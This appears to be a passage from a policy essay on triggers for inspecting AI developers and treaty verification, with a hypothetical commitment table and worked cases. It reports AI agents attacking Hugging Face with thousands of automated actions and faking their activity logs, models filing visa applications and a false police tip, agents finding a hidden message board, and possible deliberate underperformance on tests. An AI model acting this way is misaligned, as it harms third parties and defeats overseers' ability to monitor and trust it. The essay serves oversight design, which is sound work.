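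The drafters expect reports to matter most where outside signals are weak. They think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week. A technician who had installed a small hidden cluster might be the only source of evidence about it.

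Credible information from any source could lead to a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could receive up to 20 inspections a year, compared with the three a year that the Soviet Union would accept in 1963.

The treaty's weak point is that its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Article X of the draft does not exclude the suspected government from the decision, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory, a power the Soviet Union wanted in 1958. Each country would also have to approve the inspectors. The drafters say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council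 stops it, and the accused government has no vote.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, with full access to the treaty organisation's data. Either could then detect a violation without the other's consent, though it still could not send inspectors. An automatic trigger like the Uppsala group's would fit well here. A measured anomaly would trigger an inspection without a vote, and the council could keep its consensus rule for cases based only on reports.

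### More monitoring exposes more secrets

Combining triggers means collecting more information, some of it unrelated to compliance. Daley takes up an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that access good enough to reassure one government also shows it the other's vulnerabilities. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do military work.

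Better analysis both eases and worsens this problem. Someone could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless-looking totals, especially by combining them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data with future AI systems. Daley describes a loop in which a government restricts data because it fears exposure, the missing data raise doubts about its compliance, and its rival then demands more access.

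When the inspecting side uses intelligence to choose what to inspect, each inspection also reveals to the host something about what that side knows. If the inspecting side's choices are right too often, the host will start looking for the source.

Daley's partial answer is "filterability". Monitoring should separate the information a treaty needs from other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state, and Daley expects some leakage to remain. An outside trigger helps limit leakage if its signal is coarse, such as a monthly total from a meter, and if inspectors see the details only after an alarm.

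### A sample commitment

The following hypothetical commitment uses invented numbers. Several AI developers make it together with a government testing institute, and a contract or law guarantees the institute's access. It covers reports and two kinds of outside event, a break-in and a test score.

| Part | Break-in | Test score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | At least 1,000 unauthorised actions in an hour, apparently by an AI agent | A model completes a 32-step practice cyberattack in at least 15 of 50 attempts | A specific, dated statement that a developer has hidden an incident, training run or test result |
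| Measurer | The organisation under attack | The institute | None |
| Certifier | An independent registrar | The same registrar | The same registrar |
| Selector | The institute, helped by reports and intelligence, plus a lottery | None, because the rule applies to every model | The institute, up to four times a year for each developer |
| Response | All developers search their logs, and the institute inspects some of them | No release or internal use with internet access until safeguards pass a test | Inspection |
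| Review date | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |

The registrar has the role that the 1963 outline gave to the Executive Officer. It checks within 24 hours whether the signal has reached the stated level, but does not assess who was responsible or how dangerous the event was. For a report, it checks only that the statement names something inspectors could examine. Anyone may submit a report, and the registrar keeps their identity from the developers.

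After a certified break-in, every developer must preserve its logs immediately and say within 72 hours whether its agents were involved. The institute chooses which answers to check, and a public lottery gives each remaining developer a one-in-five chance of inspection. Inspectors may examine the developer's logs and the network records of its data centres. A developer whose agents were responsible must suspend that type of test until the institute has approved its repairs.

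If a model reaches the test score, the institute's staff test its safeguards by trying to trick it into helping with a cyberattack. The safeguards pass only if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. The developer gives the institute the version it intends to release, with and without its safeguards.

The institute also makes two unannounced visits a year to each developer, on dates drawn by lot. These visits give informants some protection, because an inspection no longer implies that somebody complained.

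The review can change any number in the table, but not while the institute is testing a model. If the parties cannot agree, the old numbers stay in force. Without this rule, a developer could stall the review to escape a threshold its next model was about to cross.

The developers could file the commitment in a public registry like the one Mengesha (2026) proposes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each submit time-stamped plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger fired. Mengesha expects resistance, because explicit triggers take away flexibility that managers value when competitors are close behind.

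### The commitment and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face would have met the condition for a break-in because it involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours. Hugging Face could have sent its records to the registrar immediately, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI and every other participating developer would then have had three days to search their logs.

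This resembles the 1960 rule for located earthquakes. Seismologists knew where a tremor had occurred but not whether it was a bomb, while Hugging Face knew that it was under attack but not where the attack came from. In both cases, an investigation can start before the certifier settles the open question.

OpenAI's agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so an honest search might have found nothing. Inspectors therefore need the data centre's network records too. OpenAI would have had no power to set the dates that investigators could examine, whereas it did set them when it invited METR and Redwood Research.

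But the trigger would have fired only after the break-in, and only if Hugging Face had noticed the attack and shared its records. A company that feared embarrassment might not disclose an attack, so even this trigger depends partly on someone's willingness to report.

The threshold of 1,000 actions would also miss small incidents, such as the visa applications and the false police tip from Anthropic's models. Lowering the threshold to a single action would catch both, but it would also catch a lot of spam.

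Even at 1,000 actions, most alarms would probably be false, because criminals also use AI agents. If there were 200 certified break-ins a year and developers' own tests caused four of them, 98 percent of the alarms would be false. Six participating developers would together run 1,200 log searches a year. They could automate much of this work, so this many false alarms would be tolerable, but the institute could inspect only a small share of their answers.

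Keeny's reasoning about deterrence does not apply well here either. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, so a higher chance of inspection would not have deterred the attack. It might have led the company to build a more secure test environment or to investigate the irregular activity it noticed in May. A report-driven trigger could have helped at that point, because an engineer outside the safety team could have filed a report. But she would have had to realise that the activity was more than a technical fault.

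### The commitment and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold when the company was testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the sample commitment would have provided one. The institute would have given Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 50 attempts each at the same practice attack, and any model that succeeded at least 15 times would have needed the same safeguards, whichever company had made it.

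Luck affects the result more when a test has fewer attempts. With a threshold of three successes in ten attempts, a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would set off the trigger in 32 percent of tests. With a threshold of 15 in 50, it would do so in only 6 percent. A model that succeeds half the time would almost certainly set off the trigger in the longer test, but would fail to do so about 5 percent of the time in the shorter one.

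More attempts cannot help if the practice attack is a poor guide to real attacks or if the model deliberately underperforms. The institute would also depend on Anthropic to provide the right version of the model.

Reports are most useful for this last problem. An employee who knew that her company had submitted a weakened version could tell the registrar, and inspectors could compare that version with the original to find out whether the company had manipulated its score. The institute's scoring would still identify dangerous models that no employee had thought to complain about.

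The commitment would not bind a developer that had not joined it. If Anthropic had considered a cyber threshold unworkable in its own policy, it might have refused one written by somebody else. A law could remove that choice, but only within its jurisdiction.

The test would also become outdated quickly. Once every new model completed the practice attack easily, the trigger would no longer distinguish between models, and the commitment would become a permanent requirement for all of them. The institute would need a harder test by the review date, and developers would have a commercial interest in arguing about it.

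The two kinds of trigger can also fail together. If the OpenAI agents that found a hidden message board in July had used it without attacking anyone, no outside organisation would have recorded a break-in, and the model's test score would have been the same. An employee could not have reported a message board that nobody had noticed. One of the institute's two unannounced visits might have uncovered it, if the inspectors had come at the right time and checked the right logs.
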